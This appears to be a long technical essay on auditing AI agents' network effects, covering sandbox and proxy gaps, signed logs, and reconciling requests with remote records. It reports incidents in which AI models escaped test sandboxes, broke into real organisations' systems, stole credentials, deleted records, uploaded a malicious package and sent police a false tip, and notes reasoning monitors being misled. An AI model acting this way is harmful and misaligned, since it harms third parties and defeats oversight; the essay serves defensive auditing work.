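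An operator can test whether forced routing works. Before each agent starts, *Permission Denied* runs probes that try to get around the restrictions, for example from a shell inside another shell or through an unusual port. Other probes check that permitted operations still succeed. If a required probe fails, the evaluation discards the sandbox and starts a new one. But probes test only the routes their designers thought of. In September 2026, according to Ghosh, OpenAI reported that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside service by a route the network filter did not cover.

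An agent has to reach its language model, and that route can also leave a gap in the record. Some model providers offer tools such as web search and code execution that run on the provider's own machines, so the tools' traffic never passes through the operator's proxy. An operator who allows all traffic to the provider would record the request but not the sites the tools contacted. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, a system for running coding benchmarks in which no environment has a direct route outside. A separate relay carries the agent's requests to the model, and by default it forwards only requests for the model's output, which excludes the provider's tools.

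### Jobs that run without the recorder

GitLab runs agent jobs ("flows") on build machines called runners. A sandbox developed by Anthropic checks each flow's network requests against a list of permitted hosts. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a flow runs without the sandbox if the container image lacks the sandbox software or the job lacks the privileges to create a sandbox. The flow can then reach anything the runner can, and the only sign is a warning in the job log. An operator who searched only for refused connections would find none, and couldn't tell this flow from one that followed the rules.

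An administrator can make such jobs fail instead, but the check only looks for a command named `srt`, and a project that supplies its own image can give that name to any program. GitLab therefore says the setting can't guarantee isolation for these projects. It recommends restricting outbound traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the runner's host.

Even a working sandbox may cover only part of a job. GitLab runs a project's `setup_script`, which prepares the environment, outside the sandbox and with the triggering user's access token available. GitHub says that its Copilot agent's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, not setup steps or MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. If the agent in step B had opened the issue through an MCP server for the tracker, the firewall would not have covered the request.

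When a recorder blocks traffic it can't handle, the disruption alerts the operator to the problem. On 3 June 2026, Duo Agent Platform flows with GitLab's default agent setup could not start. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) attributes this to a configuration change and to the sandbox's proxy, which did not support WebSocket, a protocol for long-lived two-way connections. GitLab released a fix the same day. If the sandbox had let that traffic bypass the proxy, the flows would have started normally, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the gap in the log.

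An operator also has to check whose activity a log covers. Docker's audit logs include only sandboxes on developers' own machines, and only those of signed-in users whom the company governs under a paid licence. A developer may have no entries because the agent ran in a cloud sandbox.

Logging settings can leave similar gaps. By default, Agent Firewall's local log uses the level `warn`, which records only blocked requests. If the policy permitted all 46 requests in the example session, the local log would record none of them. A separate audit log goes to Coder's central server and includes permitted requests at every log level. It records the method, the URL and the rule that matched, but not the server's response status. A Coder setting can turn the audit log off. Before an operator treats an empty log as evidence, it is worth making one harmless request and checking that it appears.

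### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's Tracekit Box (October 2026) combines forced routing with a signed record of each decision. Its virtual machines have no network card. Each is connected to its host, the computer it runs on, only by a direct channel called vsock. A forwarder inside the virtual machine passes proxy requests over this channel to a proxy on the host. A program that ignores the proxy settings has no other network to use.

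When a command tries to connect to a permitted host, the proxy looks up and checks the host's address. It refuses private addresses and the special addresses from which cloud machines obtain credentials, even if the operator's list includes them. The proxy then requests a decision from the signer, a separate program that the virtual machine can't reach. The signer records and signs the decision before the proxy connects to the checked address. For a host that isn't on the list, the signer decides first, and the proxy then waits up to two minutes for a person to approve the connection.

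A recorder that writes its entry after a connection can crash before writing it, leaving a real upload unrecorded. Tracekit Box writes the entry before opening the connection, so a crash between the two leaves an entry for a connection that never opened. An operator can check an extra entry but has no way to find a missing one.

If the signer isn't running, the program that manages the virtual machines won't start unless the operator explicitly chooses an unrecorded mode. If the signer stops responding during a job, Tracekit Box refuses every later connection and every later command from the host. If the signer can't accept a record that is essential for a later review, such as the use of a credential, Tracekit Box stops the job and writes a gap record with the type and number of missing entries and the reason.

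Less important losses don't stop the job. If the signer can't store the outcome of an action, Tracekit Box counts the loss in a gap record and continues. If a program repeatedly tries to reach a forbidden host, Tracekit Box records up to 20 refusals a second, then adds a summary with the number it left out. A reader can therefore tell whether nothing happened during a period or the recorder failed.

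The drawback is that a broken signer stops everyone's work. GitLab's default keeps flows running when the sandbox fails, which makes sense for a routine code review. When a job holds a token for a public package registry, though, interrupting it is usually better than allowing an upload that nobody can trace.

#### Signatures and who could forge them

The signer links a job's records in a hash chain to make later changes detectable. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so altering or removing record 40 would break the link from record 41. The signer also signs each record and periodically signs a checkpoint, a single hash that represents its whole log at that time. When the job ends, the operator can export the records as a bundle that anyone can check offline with Tracekit's verification tool.

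Anyone who has the signing key can sign a false history, so a signature can be trusted only if the key is well protected. If the signer runs under the same user account as the rest of Tracekit Box, the agent can't reach the key from inside its virtual machine, but any other program under that account could. If the signer has its own account, only the machine's administrator and anyone who controls that account can reach the key. An operator can also have a witness on another machine sign the checkpoints, so that a later rewrite would conflict with the witness's copy. Every bundle in Ghosh's evaluation had the signer under the shared account and no witness, which is the weakest arrangement.

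A valid signature also doesn't show that the record is complete. The verification tool classed the demonstration bundle's network records as only reported by the software that submitted them. It doesn't take into account that the virtual machine had no other route to the network. As Ghosh points out, a reader must also trust that the bundle came from such a machine. The bundle includes a statement that it did, but in this arrangement the statement isn't proof.

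#### Tests and limits

Ghosh ran 13 checks of the complete system on real hardware, and all passed. One confirmed that the virtual machine had no network interface except the internal one that programs use to talk to each other. In others, a request to an unlisted host waited for approval until the client timed out, the proxy refused a request to a cloud credentials address, and a Python package from a permitted registry installed normally. A separate test confirmed that the system would not start without a signer. Each check covers one example of a rule, so it doesn't establish that the rule holds in every case.

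Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to find errors. The 15 fuzzing targets produced nine findings, six of them in the proxy, and all have since been fixed. In the most serious case, a malformed request could have carried a real credential to another site while the record listed only the permitted site. The record's signatures would still have been valid, so the accuracy of a signed log also depends on the software that interprets each request before signing.

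The demonstration job has 102 signed records. Of these, 46 are decisions about 7 commands and 39 connections, 46 are the outcomes of those decisions, and 10 are other events, such as the start of the job and one use of a credential. Because the 39 counts decisions rather than open connections, it includes a request to `example.com` that the signer allowed but that never went through, because no person approved it. It excludes a request to a cloud credentials address, which the proxy refused before it reached the signer. The signer's default rules flagged all 39 connections as noteworthy, so the flags would not have helped a reviewer find the unusual one.

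A person typed the commands in this demonstration. Ghosh acknowledges that no study has yet put a capable agent in the system and told it to escape, and reports no measurements of the delay that signing adds. Ghosh both wrote Tracekit, the signer and verification tool, and did the evaluation. The project's account mentions rounds of independent review, but no results from an outside group accompany the evaluation.

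The record contains less than a request capture does. By default, the proxy can read only the host, port and server name of an HTTPS connection, unless it is adding a credential for that host. The example session would leave six entries such as `https://tracker.example:443`, without the byte counts that a connection log includes. When the proxy does add a credential, it terminates TLS and records each use of the credential. If every call in step E carried the API's token, there would be 40 such records, but they contain only the credential's name and the host, so the 3 writes would look the same as the 37 reads. An optional setting makes the proxy read traffic to every permitted HTTPS host, but it then records paths and statuses only for requests to language models.

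Some permitted hosts also fetch data from other hosts for a client. Ghosh's example is the public Go package proxy, which contacts whatever host a package's name points to. An agent could use it to send information to a host of its choice, and the record would list only the package proxy. Ghosh also warns that a record can pass verification even if the job was faulty or harmful, because verification shows only that nobody has changed the record.

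Tracekit Box could still be useful alongside a request capture, because the two records would have separate faults and the operator could check that every captured request belongs to a signed connection.

### Matching requests to commands

A complete record still may not show which command sent a request, which the operator needs to know to explain a change or correct the script that made it. In the example session the commands ran one after another, so their start and finish times were enough to match requests to commands. If the agent had instead left the script from step E running in the background for its 41.7 seconds and meanwhile run a second Python script that called the same API, the proxy would have logged two sets of requests to `api.example`, at the same time and from the same kind of program.

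Separating one session from another is easier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes that add their identity to each tunnel, so that a shared proxy can log requests by sandbox. *Aegis OS* (2026) explains that on Linux, one agent's sandbox can find the channel to another agent's proxy, so every connection must include a random token that belongs to its own sandbox. Without the token, an agent could send requests that would be logged as another agent's.

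King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested whether records from different sessions stay separate. They ran each session in its own container with its own copy of `strace`, a program that records system calls. In ten trials with three sessions at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events carried a tag from another session. This method ties an event to a session but not to one command within it. The tracer also ran inside the agent's container, where a hostile agent could interfere with it, so the result holds only if none did. Ghosh kept all recording on the host for this reason.

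#### Process trees

A recorder can distinguish two scripts in the same session by tracking which process started which. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this from inside the Linux kernel. It builds a tree of the agent's processes, so it can trace a connection back through `curl` and the shell to the agent. It also links a model's response to events in the following 100 to 500 milliseconds, and searches the arguments of later system calls for file names, URLs and commands from the response. The tool increased running time by an average of 2.9% across three development tasks, each repeated three times.

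The process tree is the main way to tell the two Python scripts apart, because each is a separate process with its own place in the tree. The time window covers the start of a script but not a request that it sends 40 seconds later, and text matching fails if the URL appears only inside a file that the agent wrote earlier.

The operator then has to match the process to an entry in the proxy's log. A kernel recorder can log the port from which a process connected to the proxy, and the operator can look for that port in the proxy's log if the proxy also records the client's port. The times have to match as well, because the system reuses port numbers. A program name alone would not be enough, because both scripts would appear under `python`. NVIDIA's OpenShell also logs each process ID, which would distinguish them. GitHub's Copilot firewall reports the command itself, but only in warnings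 about requests it blocked.

Process trees can also link a connection to the wrong command. Gradle, a build tool for Java projects, starts a background process for the first build and reuses it for later ones. If an agent runs `gradle test` and later `gradle publish`, the upload comes from a process that the test command started, so the tree links the upload to `gradle test`.

#### Two records of the agent's commands

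Qu and colleagues logged shell commands in their study of agents that do more than the user asked. They placed substitutes for programs such as `rm`, `git` and `curl` where the shell would find them first. Each substitute records the time, session, command, arguments and working directory, along with the action's type and severity. The researchers found that this log misses the agent's built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files, which don't go through the shell. They therefore also collected the events that each agent product emits about its own actions, and converted both sources into the same format.

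This is a record of commands, not of network traffic. In the example session, the substitutes would record the arguments of `curl` in step A and of `git push` in step C. They would miss the requests in steps B and E, which a Python library sends without running `curl`. The event stream would include the command that started each script, but not the 40 calls that the API script made. A command that gives a program's full path, such as `/usr/bin/curl`, also bypasses the substitute, although the event stream still includes its text. Comparing the channels can reveal such gaps, since a `git push` in the event stream without a matching entry from the substitute means the agent ran it some other way.

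An operator can join this record to the proxy's log by giving every command its own identifier. V7 gives each run a token that the client sends to the proxy, and a harness could give each command its own token by putting a new one in the proxy address. In the overlapping case, the API script and the second script would then have different tokens, so the operator wouldn't need to compare times.

The method only covers programs that read the proxy variables, so the operator also has to block other routes. Firewall rules that redirect traffic regardless of a program's proxy settings would complete the log, but the redirected requests would have no token to link them to a command. Background processes are still a problem. Gradle's background process, for example, keeps the token of the command that started it, even when later commands reuse the process. The harness can stop such processes after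 each command, or turn off reuse and accept slower builds.

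## Reconciliation: matching sent requests with the remote system's own record

Even a complete capture, with every request matched to a command, shows only the agent's side of each exchange. Reconciliation means comparing the recorded write requests with the remote system's own record and explaining every difference. Accountants do much the same when they compare a company's books with its bank statement and explain any payment that appears in only one of them.

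### Why only the remote application can confirm a change

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a 1984 paper by the MIT computer scientists Saltzer, Reed and Clark, gives the reason for consulting the remote system. It argues that certain functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the programs at the two ends of a connection. Anything between those programs can make the functions faster but cannot provide them on its own.

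The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from computer A to computer B. Even if the network checks every packet, the file can be corrupted when A reads it from disk, when a program on either machine copies it, or when B writes it. The paper proposes that the program on B read the stored file back from disk, compute a checksum (a short value that changes if the content does) and send it to A. The transfer counts as complete only if this matches A's checksum of the original. With this check, a perfectly reliable network would save some retries but would not make the result more correct.

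The paper also describes what can happen without such a check. A network at MIT checked packets on each hop between its gateways, so programmers assumed that their data was safe. But one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data in its own memory, corrupting source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to find and correct the errors by comparing the files with old listings.

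Confirmations of delivery have a similar weakness. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified the sender whenever it had delivered a message to the destination computer. According to Saltzer and colleagues, applications found this of little use, because the computer could fail after receiving a message but before acting on it. The sender needs a reply from the target application itself, stating whether it acted on the message.

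An egress proxy is like those gateways. It can record that it forwarded the new issue in step B of the example session, but only the tracker can confirm that it stored the issue. A captured 201 (created) is good evidence, but it describes only one moment and may have come from a machine in front of the tracker. Reading the issue back from the tracker corresponds to host B reading the file from its disk.

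The paper is about where designers should put functions, not about investigating what a program did. But it allows for lower-level mechanisms that save work, and a request capture is one. Without a capture, an operator would have to look for any kind of change in every service the agent might have used. The capture from the example session gives the operator seven specific writes to look up.

### When the response never arrives

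When a write request gets no response, as in the first attempt of step B, the client cannot tell whether the server made the change. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a crashed machine is hard to distinguish from one whose reply is lost or late. If the client retries after a lost reply, the retry is a duplicate that only the application can detect.

Lower layers can remove only the duplicates they create themselves. TCP, for example, discards a packet that arrives twice. But the script in step B opened a new connection and sent the issue again, so TCP treated the second attempt as new data. The proxy can compare the bodies and find the same 1,200 bytes sent twice within 32 seconds, but a match doesn't show whether the repeat was a mistake. A script may have a good reason to send the same request twice, such as adding two identical items to an order.

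The danger of a retry depends on how precisely the request identifies the change. Saltzer and colleagues describe SWALLOW, a storage system in which each write names an object and its version. The storage server can recognise a repeated write from those two values, so the network does not need to filter out duplicates. Some of the writes in the example session work in a similar way:

| Write | Result of sending it twice | What a retry reveals about an unanswered first attempt |
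|---|---|---|
| B: new issue | Two issues | Nothing, because the tracker answers 201 either way |
| C: `git push` | The branch moves once | Git finds that the server already has the commit, if the first attempt worked |
| D: `npm publish` | One version, if the registry accepts each version number only once | The registry refuses the repeat, if the first attempt worked |
| E: closing a task | The task is closed | Nothing, unless the script reads the task before retrying |

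If the response to the first package upload is lost and the registry refuses the second because the version already exists, the log ends with an error even though the agent published the package. An operator who looked only at the last status would wrongly conclude that publication had failed. The refusal alone does not prove that the agent's upload succeeded, because somebody else could have published the same version number in the meantime. Comparing the uploaded file's hash with the registry's settles the question.

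#### Idempotency keys

A new issue lacks an identifier, but the client can supply one by sending the same label, called an idempotency key, with every attempt to create the issue. The server stores the key with the outcome of the first attempt, and if the key arrives again, it returns that outcome instead of creating another issue. If the tracker in step B had supported idempotency keys and the script had used one, only one issue would exist, and the response to the second attempt would contain its number even if the first attempt had created it.

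In *OpenPort Protocol*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) include idempotency keys in a proposed specification for gateways that a service would put between its application and AI agents. They expect agents to retry unexpectedly, and count the resulting duplicate effects among the harmless-looking failures that a service has to handle. In their design, each combination of an application's identifier and an idempotency key must correspond to exactly one outcome, and the gateway has to recognise repeated requests.

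An idempotency key works only if every attempt carries the same one. When an HTTP library creates the key and retries automatically, the retry uses the same key. When an agent notices a timeout and reruns the script, the script will probably create a new key, and the tracker will treat the request as a new issue. The harness could avoid this by deriving the key from the session and the task instead of letting the script generate a random one.

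An agent may also write the issue again in different words, so even the text no longer matches. Zhu and colleagues tell clients not to regenerate a request after the gateway has checked its likely impact. The gateway can store the checked request and give the client a short-lived handle to it, so the client does not have to resend the content.

If a service offers no such protection, the operator has to resolve unknown outcomes afterwards.

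### The procedure

The steps are the same for any service, although the details of each query differ:

1. Extract the write requests from the capture, using the rules for each service. Include requests that got no response, requests that the server refused, and requests to unfamiliar services that may have changed something.
2. Find an identifier for each one. The best identifiers come from receipts, such as an issue number or the branch and commit that Git's report confirms. For a request without a response, use the account, the destination, a hash of the content and the time.
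3. Query the remote record. A code host such as GitHub has the branch's commits and, for organisations, an audit log of who did what. Cloud providers keep logs of API calls, and a package registry publishes metadata for each version, including the file's hash.
4. Sort the results into four classes, and explain everything that is not simply confirmed.

| Class | What the operator finds | Possible explanations |
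|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The change, as the agent sent it | None needed |
| Not found | A captured write with no trace on the remote system | The server refused it, never received it, or has not listed it yet; someone removed the result; the service keeps no history |
| Altered since | The agent's change, followed by another change to the same thing | A person or another program edited it |
| Found without a request | A change linked to the session that no captured request asked for | A command bypassed the proxy; another system reacted to a captured request; someone else used the same credential |

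The operator should use a separate read-only credential for the queries. This keeps the operator's activity apart from the agent's in the remote record, and it prevents a mistake in the reconciliation script from changing anything on the remote system.

Delays and clock differences can put a write in the wrong class. A new item can take minutes to appear in a service's list, so an operator should repeat a query before accepting "not found". HTTP responses normally include a `Date` header with the server's time, which the operator can compare with the proxy's own timestamp to find the clock difference.

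Some services store only the current state of a record. In step E the script sent a request to close task 311 and got status 200. If the task is open when the operator looks, either the API ignored the field or somebody reopened the task later. The operator can tell which from a history of changes, but not from the current state alone.

The remote system's record may also omit the relevant changes. By default, CloudTrail, Amazon's log of calls to its cloud services, records the creation of a storage area but not uploads or deletions of individual files in it. Unless someone turned on more detailed logging beforehand, the lack of a deletion entry doesn't show that no file was deleted.

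A branch may have moved since the agent's push, so checking where it points now is not enough. If a colleague has added commits, the agent's commit `a81b07` is still in the branch's history, which one Git command can confirm. If someone has replaced the history, the commit may be missing even though the server accepted the push. The operator then needs the code host's log of branch updates, because Git commits do not record who moved a branch or when.

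Approval systems add another intermediate state. Under the OpenPort design, a write normally creates only a draft, which a person then approves or rejects. A successful response may therefore mean that a request is waiting for review, and the operator has to look up the draft's status later to learn whether the change happened. The specification also has an optional safeguard against acting on outdated information. The gateway hashes the relevant state when the client asks for a check, hashes it again just before the write, and refuses the write if the two hashes differ. This would stop an agent from overwriting a person's edit that it had not seen. On services without such a safeguard, it is worth checking for these overwrites during reconciliation.

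### A separate credential for each session

To find changes that match no captured request, an operator needs a way to query the remote system for everything a session did. If the agent uses a developer's personal token, the issue tracker lists both the agent's issues and the developer's own under the developer's name. An issue without a captured request may then have come from the agent by a route that the proxy missed, or from the developer working manually.

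If each session has its own account or token, and the service records which one made each change, the operator can list every change made with that credential. Removing the changes that match captured requests leaves a short list to explain. Because the service's record is separate from the recorder's, comparing them also tests whether the recorder missed any requests. For example, searching the tracker by credential would show a deletion that bypassed the proxy, even one too small to stand out in the byte totals.

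The OpenPort specification supports this kind of search. It requires an audit event for every write that the gateway allows, refuses or fails to complete. The event's metadata includes identifiers such as those of the application and the agent's key, a token that the service's administrator can revoke. An operator could register one application and give each session its own agent key, so that the audit events would show which session made each write. Idempotency keys would still work if a later session retried an earlier session's request, because the gateway checks for duplicates per application, not per agent key.

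Searching by credential is less useful when the proxy adds the real token. A command that bypasses the proxy has only a placeholder and cannot log in, so few unexplained changes should appear under the session's name. Any that do deserve attention, because the token may have leaked.

The method misses writes made without the operator's credential. Anyone can submit a public web form without logging in. An agent can also create its own account, as Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 did on PyPI in 2026 before uploading a malicious package. A search for the operator's tokens would not have found that upload. Changes that another system makes in response to a write, such as a build, usually appear under that system's account.

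### The example session reconciled

The capture has seven write requests. Suppose the session had its own account on each service, and the operator runs the queries the next day. The identifiers and times below are invented.

| Captured write | Query | Remote record | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: new issue, no response | Issues by the session's account | Issue 2071, created 10:04:41, same text | Confirmed |
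| B: new issue, 201 | Issue 2072, from the response | Created 10:05:12, same text | Confirmed |
| C: push | Branch `fix-login`, commit `a81b07` | The branch points to that commit | Confirmed |
| D: package upload | `shop-tools` 1.4.2 and its hash | Version listed, same hash | Confirmed |
| E: close task 311 | History of task 311 | Closed 10:15:14 by the session, reopened 14:20 by a person | Altered since |
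| E: update task 318 | History of task 318 | Updated by the session | Confirmed |
| E: update task 340 | History of task 340 | Updated by the session | Confirmed |
| None | Builds that used commit `a81b07` | Deployed to a test server at 10:10:05 | Found without a request |

Six of the seven writes are confirmed, but one of the six is a duplicate. The tracker stored the issue on the first attempt, but the response was lost and the retry created a second copy. The operator could not tell this from the capture alone, because it had no response for the first attempt. The receipt for the second attempt contains only issue number 2072, so the operator had to search by account to find issue 2071. If the tracker had listed only issue 2072, the first attempt would be classed as "not found" and there would be no duplicate to deal with.

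The history of task 311 shows that the update worked and that a person later reopened the task. Without that history, an operator might see the open task and suspect the script, or rely on the capture and report the task as closed. The reopening may also be useful feedback on the agent's work, because the person presumably had a reason for it.

The captured requests don't include one for the deployment. The code host started it because the project is set to deploy every pushed branch to a test server. The build system recorded it under its own account, so the operator can find it by searching for the commit but not for the session's credential. The operator can't distinguish a deployment with no matching request from one that somebody triggered by other means until they check the project's build instructions or the code host's settings, where the automatic deployment is configured.

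The eight rows are still an incomplete account of the session's consequences, because an operator can reconcile requests only against records that someone keeps and is willing to share.

#### The same exercise with only a connection log

The connection log for this session has six lines, none of which records a write request. The log doesn't identify an issue, branch, package version or task, so the operator starts the second step of the procedure without an identifier. It does list five hosts to query, a time window for each connection, and byte counts.

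When the session has separate credentials, the remote records can make up for part of this. The tracker lists two issues by the session's account, which fits the two connections to it. The code host recorded a branch update at the time of the fourth connection. The registry has a new version, and its file size fits the 212,400 bytes sent. The API's history shows three changes by the session, all within the 41.7 seconds the connection was open.

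But the operator can only describe what each service has kept. The log would look much the same if the API script had sent five writes and the service had rejected two of them. The "not found" class is always empty, because the operator has no list of what the agent tried to do. The operator also can't tell whether someone edited issue 2071 after the agent created it, unless the tracker keeps old versions.

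If the session shared a developer's token, even the matches would be doubtful, because any issue the developer opened between 10:04 and 10:06 would fit the log equally well. The log would then show little more than that the agent's machine connected to these five hosts and sent at most a certain amount to each.

### Finding the sessions that need checking

An operator has to know which sessions to reconcile. When thousands of agents run in environments that supposedly have no internet access, the operator has no reason to look for outbound effects until something goes wrong elsewhere.

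In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. According to the prompts, the models had no such access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left a route open.

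The review found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The search began on 23 July, and Anthropic identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

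The two organisations whose systems the models broke into were not looking for an intruder, and the evidence that led to the discovery was on the sender's side. An operator who finds a write in a capture may therefore be the only person able to tell the remote system's owner about it, and the owner's silence does not show that nothing happened.

#### The missed batch

The July review also missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, which record what a model wrote, what commands it ran and what they returned. Anthropic found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

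In this incident, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model found a password on a third party's system and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed account settings to make the system easier to reach, and read one person's personal information. Copying data is a read, so a reconciliation limited to write requests would find the changed settings but miss the stolen credentials. If an agent may have entered a system without permission, the operator has to check its reads as well.

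Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in the first review. These came from other kinds of tests, from training and from the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though there may have been less serious ones.

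Searching transcripts for web addresses shows only indirectly which sessions reached the internet. A connection log recorded outside each test environment could show this directly if it covered every route, because any connection to a public address would stand out in an environment that should have none. In its July report, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking the internet routes beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

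Transcripts contain information that network records lack, such as the task and the model's stated reasons. Those reasons helped Anthropic distinguish a model that stopped when it recognised a real system from one that continued. But they can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read models' reasoning, on the known incidents. It found that they would have missed the upload to PyPI because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A network record of an upload to PyPI's real address contains no such reasoning, so a rule that flags every package upload would have caught it.

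The first account of an incident may also be incomplete. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company therefore has to look for missing data as well as a leak.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* highlights the gap between January and August. A company's legal duty to report an incident begins when it knows about the incident, so a company that cannot find its agents' effects has nothing to report. The article also questions whether many other developers could run a search of this size. A log of write requests, recorded as they were sent, would be far smaller to search than 481 million transcripts.

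### A false tip to the police

The widened search concerned break-ins, but a single ordinary web request can also cause trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organisations, but Philadelphia's police department confirmed that one of the websites was its own.

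On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, it filled in the form the public uses to send information about unsolved killings. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but they did not forbid the model to fill in and send ordinary forms.

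Anthropic took 72 days to find the submission, according to the dates in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It discovered the submission on 28 September, stopped the automated tests responsible and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's tip records, where a spam filter had flagged it and kept it from being forwarded to investigators. In the terms used for the example session, the write was confirmed, because the website had received and stored the message.

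A request capture would have contained the host, the time and the text of the message, enough to recognise a serious problem and help the police find the entry. It could not have shown what the spam filter did with the tip unless the website reported that in its response. The officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so Anthropic could not have known in advance that it would be harmless. A connection log would have shown only a short visit to one of many websites, with nothing to distinguish reading the page from accusing someone.

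A credential search would not have helped either, because the public can use the form without an account. The remote record had no sign that the message came from an AI model, and the police had no reason to ask Anthropic about it, so the sender had to start the reconciliation. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Khaleej Times reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour.

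## Why a record does not reverse the change

Reconciliation gave the operator of the example session a list of what the agent changed. The tracker holds a duplicate issue, the registry offers version 1.4.2 of `shop-tools`, and a test server runs the agent's new commit. If the session was a mistake, the operator knows what to fix but still has to fix it, and for some of these changes the earlier state cannot be restored.

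### Reversal and compensation

Reversing a change returns the remote system, and everyone who acted on the change, to their earlier state, while compensation only offsets the change with a further action.

Database research has long made this distinction. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or none do. If a transaction fails halfway, the system can ignore some of its actions, such as writes to a temporary file, but must undo others, such as changes to database records. Gray called actions that nobody can undo "real" actions, such as those of a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings.

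Gray also counted the commitment of a transaction as a real action. Once a transaction commits, only a further transaction can alter its effects. For example, if an employer has underpaid someone, it makes a second payment for the difference. Gray calls this second payment a compensating transaction, and both payments stay in the books.

By the time an agent receives a response, the remote service has normally committed the change. Each step of the session is also a finished transaction with a different company. Gray describes a travel agent in the same position, who books flights, a car and a hotel for one customer. If the customer cancels, the travel agent has to cancel each booking separately with the company that took it.

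Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned this into a method for long jobs. A transaction that runs for hours holds up shorter ones, so they split it into a sequence of smaller transactions that commit separately. If the sequence stops partway, the database runs compensating transactions to amend what the finished steps did. Recent designs apply the idea to language models. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. Another system, STRATUS, has an "Undo Agent" that keeps a stack of executed actions.

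Crash recovery has the same limit. A program can save its state and return to it after a failure, but Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues warn in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that "the outside world cannot be relied on to roll back". A printer can't take back a character it has printed. When one of several cooperating programs returns to a time before it sent a message, the receiver has to go back too, or it will hold a message that the sender's restored state shows as never sent. A tracker doesn't return to its earlier state when an operator restores an agent's sandbox. Engineers call the difficulty of sending output that can't be undone the output commit problem. They solve it by sending output only from a state that the system can always recover, which keeps the program's memory consistent with what it has sent but doesn't retrieve the output.

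### The argument

The claim that a record can't reverse a change rests on four premises:

1. Undoing the change takes a new action by the remote system.
2. That action is possible only if the service offers it and the operator's credential permits it.
3. Restoring an old value requires a copy of that value, and a write request usually contains only the new one.
4. Other people and programs may have read the change, or acted on it, in the meantime.

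Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose classifying agents' actions by how well they can be undone, and set a similar test. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outside party who has seen or acted on the change. They point out that an audit log may meet only the first requirement.

Each premise is open to an objection, and some of the objections are good.

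#### A new action by the remote system

An operator can't use a connection log to undo the changes an agent made over the network, the way a database uses its log to undo a transaction. Gray compares a database's log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance. Each entry has an object's name, its old value and its new value. To undo a transaction, the database works back through the entries and restores the old values.

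A database can use its log to undo a change because the program that reads the log also controls the data. An egress proxy logs what it sent to the tracker but has no access to the tracker's database. At most, the operator can use the log to write another request that would undo the change, and the tracker may reject it.

Some changes also disappear without a request, such as a hotel reservation that lapses if nobody pays, but then the service is following its own rule and schedule. The premise therefore holds for every outbound effect, although it proves little alone, because the new action may be as simple as one PATCH request.

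#### What the service and the credential allow

An API that can change a record can usually change it back, often with the same token. This is probably true of two of the writes in step E, the updates to tasks 318 and 340.

An agent may be unable to delete what it creates, because many services let far more people add something than remove it. Almost anyone with an account can open an issue on a public GitHub repository, for example, but only people with administrative rights can delete one. Public web forms rarely let the sender withdraw a message, and a mail service can't retrieve an email from someone else's inbox. The survey *Always-On Agents* explains that external commitments often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own them. Of the 435 works it coded, only 27 expose any rollback mechanism.

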